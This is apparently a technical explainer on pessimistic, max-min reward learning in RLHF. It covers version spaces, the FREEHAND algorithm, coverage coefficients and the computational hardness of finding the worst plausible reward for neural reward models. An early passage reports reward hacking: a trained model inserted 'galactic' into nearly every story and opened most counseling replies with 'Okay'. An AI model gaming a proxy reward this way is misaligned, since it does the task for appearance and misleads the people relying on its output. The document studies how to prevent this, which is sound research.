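# Computational hardness of optimizing against the worst reward consistent with preference data

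## What does it mean to optimize against the worst reward consistent with the data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, most often a language model, on people's judgements of its output. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, usually a neural network that scores each output, and then train the system to produce outputs that score well. The system being trained is called the policy, which is a rule, usually a randomized one, for choosing what to do in each situation.

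Many reward functions fit a finite set of preference comparisons about equally well, but they can disagree sharply about outputs that nobody compared. Pessimistic methods keep all of these functions, judge each policy by the one that gives it the lowest reward, and choose the policy that does best by that measure. Theorists have shown that this rule can succeed with a moderate amount of data. However, applying it requires finding the least favorable function, and nobody knows an efficient and reliable way to do that for neural networks.

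### From comparisons to a fitted reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a typical comparison from PRISM, a public dataset. The prompt is "Who is the president of South Africa?" One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer. The record holds the prompt, the two responses and one bit for which response the annotator preferred. In robotics or games, the two items compared are trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The mathematics is nearly the same, so $\tau$ below stands for either a trajectory or a prompt with its response.

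The standard statistical model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a hidden reward $r(\tau)$ and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference:

$$P_r(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_0) = \sigma\big(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two items with equal rewards each win half the time. An item with a reward higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one with a reward higher by 3 wins about 95%. Maximum likelihood fits the model by searching a reward class $\mathcal{G}$ (all the functions that a given network can represent, for instance) for the member $\hat r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. Equivalently, $\hat r$ has the highest $L(r)$ in $\mathcal{G}$, where $L(r)$ is the sum, over all $N$ comparisons, of the logarithm of the probability that $r$ assigns to the recorded choice.

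The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities and the likelihood unchanged. We can therefore learn from comparisons how much better one response is than another, but not how good either is on its own.

The fitted reward $\hat r$ is too high for some outputs and too low for others, and training a policy against it pushes the policy toward outputs whose reward is too high. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model for 200 steps against a Bradley–Terry reward model of human preferences over short stories, and estimated real quality with a separate writing benchmark. The reward model's score kept rising, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8, and by then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever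 the prompt. In a parallel run on clinical counseling, with a reward model built from psychologists' preferences, about 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay".

More data of the same kind does not always help a policy that maximizes the best-fit reward. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs a problem with four actions in which this policy falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1 on average at every sample size $N$ above one. A pessimistic policy's shortfall on the same problem shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

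### The version space and the max-min objective

Pessimism, as this literature uses the word, means choosing a policy by a lower bound on its value instead of by its estimated value. One way to get such a bound starts from the likelihood. Fix a slack $\zeta$, the radius, and keep every reward whose log-likelihood comes within $\zeta$ of the best fit:

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}) = \{\, r \in \mathcal{G} : L(r) \ge L(\hat r) - \zeta \,\}.$$

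This is the version space. If the radius is large enough for it to contain the true reward $r^*$ with high probability, statisticians also call it a confidence set. Write $J(\pi; r)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns when $r$ does the scoring, and $J(\mu_{\text{ref}}; r)$ for the average reward of a fixed reference policy $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. The max-min objective is

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})} \big[\, J(\pi; r) - J(\mu_{\text{ref}}; r) \,\big].$$

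The objective needs the subtracted reference term to cancel constant shifts in the reward, which leave the likelihood of the data unchanged. Without it, if the class allows any constant shift, every reward in the version space can be lowered by 10, by 1,000 or by any other amount. The minimum is then minus infinity for every policy, and the objective cannot rank them. If rewards have a floor of zero, a reward can be lowered only until its lowest-scoring trajectory reaches the floor, so a policy's bound depends on a trajectory that may appear nowhere in the data.

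Zhu and colleagues give a numerical example with two actions, whose feature vectors are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The first weight adds the same amount to both actions, so comparisons carry no information about it, and it cannot affect which action is better. The uncertainty about the first action's value still grows without limit as the regularization shrinks. Subtracting $(1,0)$ from both vectors keeps the same measure of uncertainty at or below 1. For language models, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the reward of a baseline policy for the same reason, and suggests the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline.

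### An example with three rewards and two policies

In a small example, one prompt has three possible answers: a standard one, a plain one and an ornate one. Annotators compared the plain answer with the standard one 100 times and preferred the plain one 73 times. They compared the ornate answer with the standard one only twice and preferred the ornate one both times. The reference policy always gives the standard answer. The reward class contains three candidate rewards, all of which score the standard answer 0.

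| Candidate reward | Ornate answer | Plain answer | Log-likelihood | Gap to best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 3.0 | 1.0 | −58.42 | 0 |
| $r_2$ | 1.5 | 0.8 | −59.11 | 0.69 |
| $r_3$ | −1.0 | 1.2 | −61.35 | 2.93 |

The best fit is $r_1$, under which the ornate answer beats the plain one 3 to 1. But with a radius of 3, all three candidates stay in the version space. The worst reward for the policy that always gives the ornate answer is $r_3$, at −1, and the worst for the policy that always gives the plain answer is $r_2$, at 0.8, so the max-min choice is the plain answer. Because each policy has its own worst reward, one cannot compute a single "pessimistic reward" once and then train against it.

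The plain answer, which is the cautious choice, earns 2 units less reward than the ornate one if $r_1$ is the true reward, but 2.2 more if $r_3$ is. The max-min choice also depends on the radius. At a radius of 1, $r_3$ is excluded, so the ornate answer's worst score rises to 1.5 and the max-min choice matches the best-fit choice. Setting the radius for a neural network is itself a hard problem.

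### Why a lower bound is enough

The case for the max-min rule rests on a very short argument, which Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, present for a bandit, a problem with one situation and several actions. It carries over directly. Let $v(\pi)$ be the true advantage of $\pi$ over the reference policy and $v^-(\pi)$ the minimum of that advantage over the version space. If the version space contains the truth, then $v^-(\pi) \le v(\pi)$ for every policy. Let $\hat\pi$ maximize $v^-$, and let $\pi_c$ be any comparator, meaning any policy whose performance one would like to match. Then

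$$
\begin{aligned}
v(\pi_c) - v(\hat\pi) &\le v(\pi_c) - v^-(\hat\pi) && \text{because } v^- \text{ is a valid lower bound,}\\
&\le v(\pi_c) - v^-(\pi_c) && \text{because } \hat\pi \text{ maximizes } v^-.
\end{aligned}
$$

The reference terms cancel on the left, leaving the true difference in value between the two policies. The right side contains only the amount by which the bound underestimates the comparator, so the guarantee does not depend on uncertainty about any other policy.

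A policy chosen to maximize a point estimate $\hat v$ has no such protection. Its shortfall can include the error $\hat v(\hat\pi) - v(\hat\pi)$ at the chosen policy $\hat\pi$, and maximization favors policies for which this error is large. Ruling this out in advance requires accurate estimates for all policies at once, whereas the max-min rule requires data about only one good policy. In the example, if $r_1$ is true, the max-min rule guarantees a loss of at most 0.2 (1.0 minus 0.8) relative to the plain answer, but only a loss of at most 4 relative to the ornate answer.

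### FREEHAND

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee for general reward classes, neural networks included. Zhu and colleagues had covered only linear rewards. The algorithm's name is FREEHAND, and the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. In its basic form the learner knows how the environment responds to actions and lacks only the reward. The data are $N$ independent pairs of trajectories, the first of each pair from a distribution $\mu_0$ and the second from $\mu_1$, each with a preference label. The algorithm has three steps:

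1. Find the maximum-likelihood reward $\hat r$ in the class $\mathcal{G}$.
2. Form the version space of all rewards in $\mathcal{G}$ whose log-likelihood is within $\zeta$ of that of $\hat r$.
3. Return the policy that solves the max-min objective above, over all policies that may depend on the full history.

The guarantee assumes that the true reward belongs to the class and that all rewards lie between 0 and some $r_{\max}$. With a suitable radius, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the returned policy satisfies

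$$J(\pi_c; r^*) - J(\hat\pi; r^*) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{c \, C^2 \kappa^2 \log(M/\delta)}{N}}$$

for a comparator $\pi_c$ of one's choice, where $c$ is a universal constant. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

$M$ measures the size of the reward class. It is a bracketing number, roughly the number of preference models in the class that differ noticeably from one another. It appears only as $\log M$, which for linear rewards with $d$ features grows in proportion to $d$, up to a logarithmic factor.

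The factor $\kappa$ arises because the curve $\sigma$ flattens. When one item is far better than the other, annotators almost always agree, so their choices reveal little about exactly how much better it is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\kappa$ is about 5 when rewards range up to 1 and about 150 when they range up to 5, and the required number of comparisons grows with $\kappa^2$. A bound that is polynomial in $N$ can therefore still depend exponentially on the reward scale.

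The coverage coefficient $C$ describes how well the data represent the comparator. Write $\Delta_r(\tau_0,\tau_1) = r(\tau_0) - r(\tau_1)$ for the difference in reward between two trajectories. Then

$$C = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau_0 \sim \pi_c,\, \tau_1 \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\Delta_{r^*} - \Delta_r\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau_0 \sim \mu_0,\, \tau_1 \sim \mu_1}\big[(\Delta_{r^*} - \Delta_r)^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

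The numerator is the amount by which a candidate $r$ understates the comparator's lead over the reference policy. The denominator is the candidate's typical error on pairs like those in the data. $C$ is large when some reward in the class has a small error on such pairs but greatly understates the comparator's lead, and it is infinite when that error is zero. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses the same coefficient for a later method.

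The proof starts from the fact that, with high probability, no reward in the class has a log-likelihood more than a constant times $\log(M/\delta)$ above that of the true reward. A radius of that size therefore keeps the true reward in the version space. Every other member must then be close to the true reward on pairs like those in the data, with a mean squared error in reward differences of order $\kappa^2\log(M/\delta)/N$. The coefficient $C$ converts that error into an error for the comparator, which is the only error that enters the lower-bound argument.

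If the comparator is the reference policy itself, $C$ is zero, so the returned policy is at least as good as the reference, whatever else the data lack. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using one of the two distributions that generated the data as the reference. Training then cannot produce a policy worse than that distribution, again provided that the version space contains the truth.

The coverage requirement is stricter here than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward at every step. Consider two steps with actions $a$ and $b$ at each, and data that contain only the sequences $ab$ and $ba$. Under one candidate reward, $a$ earns 1 and $b$ earns 0 at each step; under a second, these values are swapped. Both sequences total 1 under both candidates, so either sequence is equally likely to be preferred, whichever candidate is true. The data include each action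 at each step, but no number of comparisons can show whether $aa$ or $bb$ is the best sequence. Zhan and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that good coverage of individual steps does not suffice when people judge whole trajectories. The data must cover the trajectories themselves, which can be exponentially harder when they are long. This limit applies to any method, regardless of its computing power.

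### A guarantee without a running time

Step 3 of FREEHAND contains two nested problems. The inner minimization finds the reward in the version space that gives a fixed policy its lowest value, which means reading down one column of the table above. The outer maximization finds the policy whose lowest value is highest. Even in the small example, this takes more than comparing two numbers, because a policy may randomize. A policy that gives the ornate answer about 14% of the time has a worst-case value of 0.90, slightly above the 0.8 from always giving the plain answer.

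With three rewards, one can check every case. Real reward classes are too large for that, though their size is easy to miss in the theorem because the bound depends only on its logarithm. A network with 1,000 weights, tiny by current standards, gives a class of at most $2^{16{,}000}$ rewards if each weight is stored in 16 bits. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11,000, which is manageable in a sample bound, but a search through the rewards one by one would never finish. Jiang and Xie use the term information-theoretic for algorithms like this, which would have to enumerate an enormous set if run as written. The theorem holds for the exact solution of the max-min problem however it is found, so it gives no bound on the time needed to find it.

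A minimization is convex when both the function to minimize and the set of allowed points are convex. A straight line between two allowed points then stays inside the set, and every local minimum is a global one, so a method that keeps moving downhill does not get stuck at a wrong answer. Without convexity, such a method may stop at a reward that is bad for the policy but far from the worst. The resulting number is then too high to be a valid lower bound, and the first line of the argument above no longer holds.

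A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP-hardness describes a problem's worst instances, and those that arise in practice may be easier.

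Theorists who study rich function classes often set computational questions partly aside by assuming an oracle, a subroutine that solves some standard task and is counted as a single step. For example, a regression oracle returns the best-fitting member of a class for any weighted dataset. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it needs only polynomially many oracle calls and polynomial additional computation. Jiang and Xie say that practitioners should be able to approximate a reasonable oracle, and that it should have an efficient implementation in simple cases such as linear classes. A sample bound cannot show whether the inner minimization reduces to such oracle calls, because that is a question about algorithms.

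Some learning problems have a proved gap between the data and the time they need. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane and colleagues, 2022) studies problems in which the value of acting optimally is a linear function of known features. A polynomial number of queries to the environment is enough to solve them, but no randomized algorithm does so in polynomial time unless NP = RP, an equality almost as unlikely as P = NP. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) shows a gap in ordinary supervised learning. It constructs classes for which the number of examples needed in principle does not grow with the number of variables $n$. If NP requires exponential time, any fast learner for these classes needs a number of examples that grows polynomially in $n$, and the classes can be chosen to make the degree of that polynomial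 as high as desired.

Both results show that a good sample bound does not guarantee a fast algorithm. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats sample bounds as targets and recommends assessing feasibility separately for each function class. Neither result concerns preference data, so neither proves that FREEHAND's third step is intractable. Zhan and colleagues do remark that the max-min step is computationally hard in general, and they propose a variant for practical use that replaces the version-space constraint with a penalty for fitting the data poorly.

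## For which kinds of reward function can the worst case be computed?

The inner minimization is easy for several classes of reward function because of how the policy's value and the training loss depend on the reward.

A policy's value is an average of rewards, so it is linear in the reward function. If there are finitely many possible outputs and $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy produces $\tau$, then

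$$J(\pi; r) - J(\mu_{\text{ref}}; r) = \sum_\tau \big[\pi(\tau) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\big]\, r(\tau).$$

The same holds when the policy receives a reward at every step. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues) writes the policy's value as $r \cdot d$, where the vector $d$ records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps.

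The inner minimization is a convex problem when the reward class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The objective is linear in the reward $r$, and the feasible set consists of the rewards in the class whose Bradley–Terry loss stays below a threshold. This set is convex because the loss is convex in $r$. One comparison contributes $-\log\sigma(z)$ to the loss, where $z$ is the reward of the preferred output minus that of the other. The second derivative of this term is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is always positive, and $z$ is linear in $r$, so each term is convex in $r$ and so is their sum. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu and colleagues observe the same convexity in a version of the objective that adds the loss as a penalty. They name linear rewards and Lipschitz rewards as two convex classes. A Lipschitz reward changes between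 two inputs by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them.

The three candidate rewards for the standard, plain and ornate answers illustrate both parts of the argument. The average of $r_1$ and $r_3$ scores the ornate answer 1.0 and the plain one 1.1. Its log-likelihood is −59.06, which is higher than −59.89, the average of the log-likelihoods of $r_1$ and $r_3$. But the class is not convex, because this average is not one of its three rewards.

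Adding the missing averages makes the class convex, but it can also change the cautious choice. With a radius of 1 and only the three original rewards, the cautious choice is the ornate answer. With averages included, a blend of 40% $r_1$ and 60% $r_3$ is within the radius (its gap to the best fit is 0.93), and it gives the ornate answer a score of only 0.6. The plain answer's worst score is still 0.8, so the plain answer becomes the cautious choice.

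Even when a reward class is convex, the optimization problem may be large, or the class may need too much data to be useful. For Lipschitz rewards, the computation needs scores only at the outputs in the data and at outputs sampled from the two policies, because any scores that respect the Lipschitz limit at those points extend to a Lipschitz function everywhere. With 2,000 points, there are 2,000 unknowns and about two million pairwise constraints, which is demanding but feasible. However, the sample bound depends on the logarithm of the size of the class, and this logarithm grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Text needs hundreds of dimensions or more, so the guarantee would require an impractically large number of comparisons.

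### Short lists of candidates

The worst case over a short list of candidate rewards can be computed exactly, without convexity. One computes the log-likelihood of each candidate, discards those outside the radius, evaluates the policy under each of the others and takes the smallest value. The candidates can be any reward functions, including five separately trained neural networks. The result may not be a valid lower bound on the policy's true value, because the true reward may not be on the list.

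Larger classes need some structure that lets one find the minimum without visiting every member.

### Linear rewards in an ellipsoid

A linear reward scores an output as $\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)$, a weighted sum of $d$ known features $\phi(\tau)$ with unknown weights $\theta$. The tabular class, which gives each output its own free score, is the special case with one feature per output. The value of a policy relative to the reference is then $\theta\cdot\mathbf{v}$, where

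$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\phi(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\phi(\tau)]$$

is the difference in mean features. (The bold letter distinguishes this vector from the true advantage $v(\pi)$.)

Suppose that the plausible weights fill an ellipsoid around the best fit $\hat\theta$:

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top \Sigma\, (\theta-\hat\theta) \le \beta^2, \qquad \Sigma = \sum_{i=1}^N z_i z_i^\top,$$

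where $z_i$ is the difference in features between the two outputs of comparison $i$. The matrix $\Sigma$, loosely called the covariance, is large in directions that the comparisons measured often, and the ellipsoid is narrow in those directions. The lowest value follows in four steps:

1. Write $\theta = \hat\theta + \delta$. The value is $\hat\theta\cdot\mathbf{v} + \delta\cdot\mathbf{v}$, and only the second term varies.
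2. Rewrite that term as $\delta\cdot\mathbf{v} = (\Sigma^{1/2}\delta)\cdot(\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{v})$.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at least $-\|\Sigma^{1/2}\delta\|\,\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{v}\|$. The first factor is at most $\beta$ inside the ellipsoid. The second is the inverse-covariance norm $\|\mathbf{v}\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{\mathbf{v}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{v}}$.
4. The choice $\delta = -\beta\,\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{v}/\|\mathbf{v}\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ lies on the ellipsoid's surface and reaches this bound exactly.

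Therefore

$$\min_\theta\; \theta\cdot\mathbf{v} = \hat\theta\cdot\mathbf{v} - \beta\,\|\mathbf{v}\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

Take $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, as if 100 comparisons had isolated the first feature and one had isolated the second. The penalty is $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$ for a policy with $\mathbf{v}=(1,0)$ and 1 for a policy with $\mathbf{v}=(0,1)$. If the fitted weights are $(1, 1.5)$, the second policy has the higher estimated value, 1.5 compared with 1, but its worst-case value is 0.5, compared with 0.9 for the first. A policy with $\mathbf{v}=(1,1)$ has a penalty of 1.005, less than the sum of the two penalties, because $\beta$ limits the adversary's changes to both weights jointly. In the worst case, the adversary lowers the second weight by 0.995 and the first by only 0.01.

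Zhu and colleagues build their pessimistic algorithm on this formula. They replace the sum of the $z_i z_i^\top$ in the definition above with the average, which rescales $\beta$, and add a small multiple of the identity matrix so that the inverse exists even if the $z_i$ do not span the whole space. They also require the weights in their set to sum to zero and have bounded length. The formula omits this restriction, which enlarges the set, so the result is still a valid lower bound but can be lower than the true minimum. The theorem gives their version of $\beta$ only up to an unspecified constant, so it does not supply a number to put into the formula.

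If the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, the lower bound understates a comparator's value by at most twice the penalty, $2\beta\|\mathbf{v}\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, once for the error of the fit and once for the amount subtracted. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, prove a guarantee of this form for any comparator and any reference policy. Zhan and colleagues apply the same Cauchy–Schwarz step to show that, for linear rewards, an empirical version of their coverage coefficient is no larger than this norm. In the linear case, the penalty therefore also measures how well the data cover the policy.

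Zhu and colleagues point out that, in the tabular class with a single prompt, $\Sigma$ becomes the Laplacian matrix of a graph in which comparisons link outputs. By a standard result on such matrices, if a policy always gives one output and the reference is another, the squared norm equals the electrical resistance between the two outputs when each comparison is a one-ohm resistor. The 100 comparisons between the plain and standard answers act in parallel and give a resistance of 1/100. The two between the ornate and standard answers give 1/2. Nobody compared the ornate answer with the plain one, but both were compared with the standard answer, so the two resistances add to 0.51. For $\beta=1$, the penalty is the square root of this, 0.71. If no chain of comparisons links two outputs, the resistance is infinite.

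Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) apply a similar distance to language models in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model compresses each response into a vector. During reinforcement learning, they penalize responses whose vectors are far, in an inverse-covariance norm, from those of responses the language model produced before this stage. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers by this measure. They state that the penalty is equivalent to the pessimistic objective in the space of compressed vectors. However, the covariance comes from the earlier model's responses, not from compared pairs, so the penalty measures how unusual a response is, which only indirectly indicates how little the comparisons reveal about it.

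### Linear rewards with the exact likelihood

The ellipsoid only approximates the version space defined by the log-likelihood. A second-order expansion around the best fit gives

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\hat\theta) - \tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H(\theta-\hat\theta), \qquad H = \sum_{i=1}^N \sigma'(\hat\theta\cdot z_i)\, z_i z_i^\top,$$

so a radius of $\zeta$ corresponds roughly to an ellipsoid with matrix $H$ and $\beta = \sqrt{2\zeta}$. The weight $\sigma'$ is 0.25 for a comparison that the fitted reward considers a toss-up and close to zero for one that it considers decided. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a matrix of this kind, the Fisher information, and obtain the same closed form. They say that their theory applies most directly to a linear reward head, meaning a final layer trained on top of a pretrained language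 model whose other weights stay fixed. With 4,096 features, $\Sigma$ or $H$ has about 17 million entries, and an ordinary computer can invert it. They also warn that if the fixed features cannot express people's preferences, the estimated rewards will be systematically biased. The set may then exclude the true reward, and the lower bound loses its guarantee.

For the exact likelihood set there is no such formula, but the problem is still convex. With $z_i$ now pointing from the rejected output to the preferred one, it is

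$$\min_\theta\; \theta\cdot\mathbf{v} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^N \log\!\big(1+e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}\big) \le -L(\hat\theta) + \zeta.$$

This minimization problem has $d$ unknowns and one convex constraint, and standard solvers reach any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Many of them also return a dual bound, which is guaranteed not to exceed the true minimum even if the solver stops early.

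The difference between the two sets can be large. In the earlier example with three answers, the standard answer's score is fixed at 0 and the other two can each have any score between −5 and 5. At a radius of 3, the worst values are as follows.

| Policy | Ellipsoid with matrix $H$ | Exact likelihood set |
|---|---|---|
| Always the plain answer | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Always the ornate answer | −16.2 | −1.26 |

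The approximation is very accurate for the plain answer, which has 100 comparisons. But the ornate answer won both of its comparisons, so its best-fitting score is the cap of 5, where the likelihood is almost flat. The quadratic approximation extends that flatness to all scores and puts the worst score far below the lower cap. The true loss steepens as the score falls and rules out scores below −1.26. Solving the convex program is therefore most worthwhile when data are scarce, which is also when pessimism matters most.

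Solving the program takes little more computation than fitting the reward. Liu and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty, which for linear rewards means minimizing the loss plus $\eta\,\theta\cdot\mathbf{v}$ for some weight $\eta>0$. This is a logistic regression with one extra linear term that lowers the policy's value. Because the class is convex, every positive radius has a matching $\eta$, which a one-dimensional search can find. The inner minimization therefore takes a few logistic regressions per policy.

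One can also build convex sets without the Bradley–Terry model. Kim and colleagues turn each comparison of two trajectories into a linear constraint on the reward. The feasible rewards then form a polyhedron, so finding the worst one for a given policy is a linear program. The constraints need slack because annotators disagree. If 73 judgements put the plain answer above the standard one and 27 put it below, constraints without slack would force the two scores to be equal. Kim and colleagues wanted a convex set to make it easy to select a particular reward. They contrast their set with that of a concurrent method for learning rewards from demonstrations, whose nonlinear penalties make the set nonconvex and selection harder.

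### All functions close to the fit

Linear classes are easy partly because a few weights describe them. The opposite extreme, a set with no restriction on the form of the reward, is easy as well. Let $\hat r$ be any fitted reward, even a neural network, and allow every function within mean squared distance $\varepsilon^2$ of it under the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[(r(\tau)-\hat r(\tau))^2\big] \le \varepsilon^2.$$

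Write $g = r - \hat r$ for the change and $w(\tau) = \pi(\tau)/\mu_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$ for the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, assuming that $\pi$ produces nothing that the reference policy never produces. The change in the policy's relative value is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)\,g\big] \;\ge\; -\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)^2\big]},$$

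again by Cauchy–Schwarz. The expectation under the root is the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})$, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. The function $g = -\varepsilon(w-1)/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ satisfies the constraint and reaches the bound, so the penalty is exactly $\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

Suppose the reference policy chooses uniformly among four responses and the new policy always gives the first. Then $w-1$ is 3 for the first response and −1 for the others, and the divergence is $(9+1+1+1)/4 = 3$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the penalty is $0.2\times\sqrt3 \approx 0.35$. The worst reward function lowers the reward for the first response by 0.35 and raises it for each of the others by 0.12, which leaves the reference policy's value unchanged.

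The version space of Zhan and colleagues is approximately a set of this type, but it is restricted to the reward class and measures distance on differences in reward. For two independent draws from the reference policy, the mean squared error of a difference is twice the variance of $g$. If $\varepsilon^2$ bounds that error, the penalty becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2/2}$. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) includes the factor of one half in its definition of the divergence, $D$, so $D = 1.5$ in the example above. The paper proves that a reward model's average error on a new policy, measured against the reference, is at most a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+D}$.

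The paper then trains policies with a penalty proportional to the divergence itself, without the square root. The two are closely related, since for every $b>0$

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2} \;\le\; b\,\chi^2 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4b}.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is optimal. Subtracting $b\,\chi^2$ therefore amounts to maximizing a looser but valid lower bound, which is tight for policies at one particular divergence. The paper's error bound has the same pair of terms, one that grows with the penalty's coefficient and one that shrinks as the coefficient increases.

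*Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the penalty to sequential decisions, using how often a policy visits states and takes actions. It proves that optimizing a proxy reward with this penalty improves the unknown true reward. The more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty averages the logarithm of $w$ over the policy's outputs. In several environments designed to provoke reward hacking, the chi-squared penalty often led to a higher true reward than the KL penalty and tended to be less sensitive to its coefficient.

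This set's weakness is that it does not tie the reward of one response to that of a similar one. The adversary can lower the score of a single sentence without changing that of a near-identical paraphrase. The penalty depends only on probabilities. A policy that always gives a response of reference probability $p$ has a divergence of $1/p - 1$, so at one in a million the penalty for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ is about 200, and most long responses from a language model are far rarer than that. The KL divergence here is only 13.8, which greatly understates how far the reward could be wrong. A linear class could still score such a response accurately if the response shares its features with others that annotators compared often. Zhan and colleagues find the same contrast in their coverage coefficient. With $\mu_1$ as the reference, the coefficient can reach the square root of the largest probability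 ratio between the comparator and the data when the class contains every function, and it is generally much smaller for restricted classes.

### What a neural reward class lacks

Neural reward models fall between these extremes. People use them because they generalize from one response to similar ones without anyone having to choose the features in advance. But a network of fixed size has none of the properties that made the worst case easy to compute for the other classes.

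| Reward class | Contains averages of its members | Scores linear in the parameters | Short enough to enumerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few candidates | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| Linear, with fixed features | Yes | Yes | No |
| All functions | Yes | Yes (the parameters are the scores) | No |
| Neural network of fixed size | Not in general | No | No |

Even a network with one input and one weight can represent two reward functions but not their average. Suppose the network computes $r_w(x) = \max(0, wx)$. With $w = 1$ it rewards positive inputs, and with $w = -1$ it rewards negative ones. The average of these two functions is $|x|/2$, which rewards both, and no single value of $w$ produces it. Averaging the weights gives $w = 0$, which makes the reward zero everywhere. A network with two such units could represent $|x|/2$, but some averages of two-unit networks can't be represented with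 two units.

The value is linear in the reward function and the loss is convex in it, regardless of what produces the scores. With a neural network, however, the feasible set is not convex, because the average of two reward functions in the set may fall outside it. Searching over the network's weights is also a non-convex problem. Zhu and colleagues remark that their algorithm "may not be directly implementable" for a neural network. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, not only its last layer. The linear formulas then describe the reward model only if one freezes its features after training, and they leave out every plausible reward function based on different features that the network could have learned from the same comparisons.

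## Why is the worst case hard to find for neural reward models?

When the reward model is a neural network of fixed size, the search for the worst plausible reward is non-convex. Convex solvers therefore lose their guarantees, but the search is not necessarily hard, since training a network is also non-convex and developers do it every day. Papers on preference learning make the stronger claim that the search is intractable, which could mean that it is NP-hard or that it is hard for the reward models people actually train. An example with two weights shows the non-convexity, and a short argument proves NP-hardness for networks with one or two hidden units. No one seems to have proved or measured the hardness for trained reward models.

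### What the papers say, and on what ground

Zhan and colleagues say that FREEHAND's max-min step is "computationally hard in general", but they neither prove this nor cite a hardness theorem. For their penalized variant, they suggest training the policy and the reward together by gradient steps, and show that unbiased estimates of both gradients are easy to compute. A gradient gives only the local slope, so this does not settle whether descent reaches the global minimum.

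Later papers say in stronger terms that FREEHAND is intractable. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, call its constrained optimization "intractable with general function approximation", meaning with reward classes of no particular structure. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, compare six earlier methods in a table and mark two of them, FREEHAND and a related method, as lacking a tractable implementation. They attribute this to both methods building a confidence set and optimizing over it. Neither paper supports its claim with a reduction from a known hard problem.

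Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, argue from experience that it is extremely difficult to construct confidence intervals for arbitrary neural networks, let alone language models. They cite a survey of uncertainty estimation in deep learning. A survey can show that existing methods work poorly, but not that a better one is impossible. The difficulty it describes is also partly statistical, because an interval can be quick to compute and still miss the true value. Kim and colleagues make the most careful claim, that pessimistic methods often lead to non-convex problems "which can be intractable".

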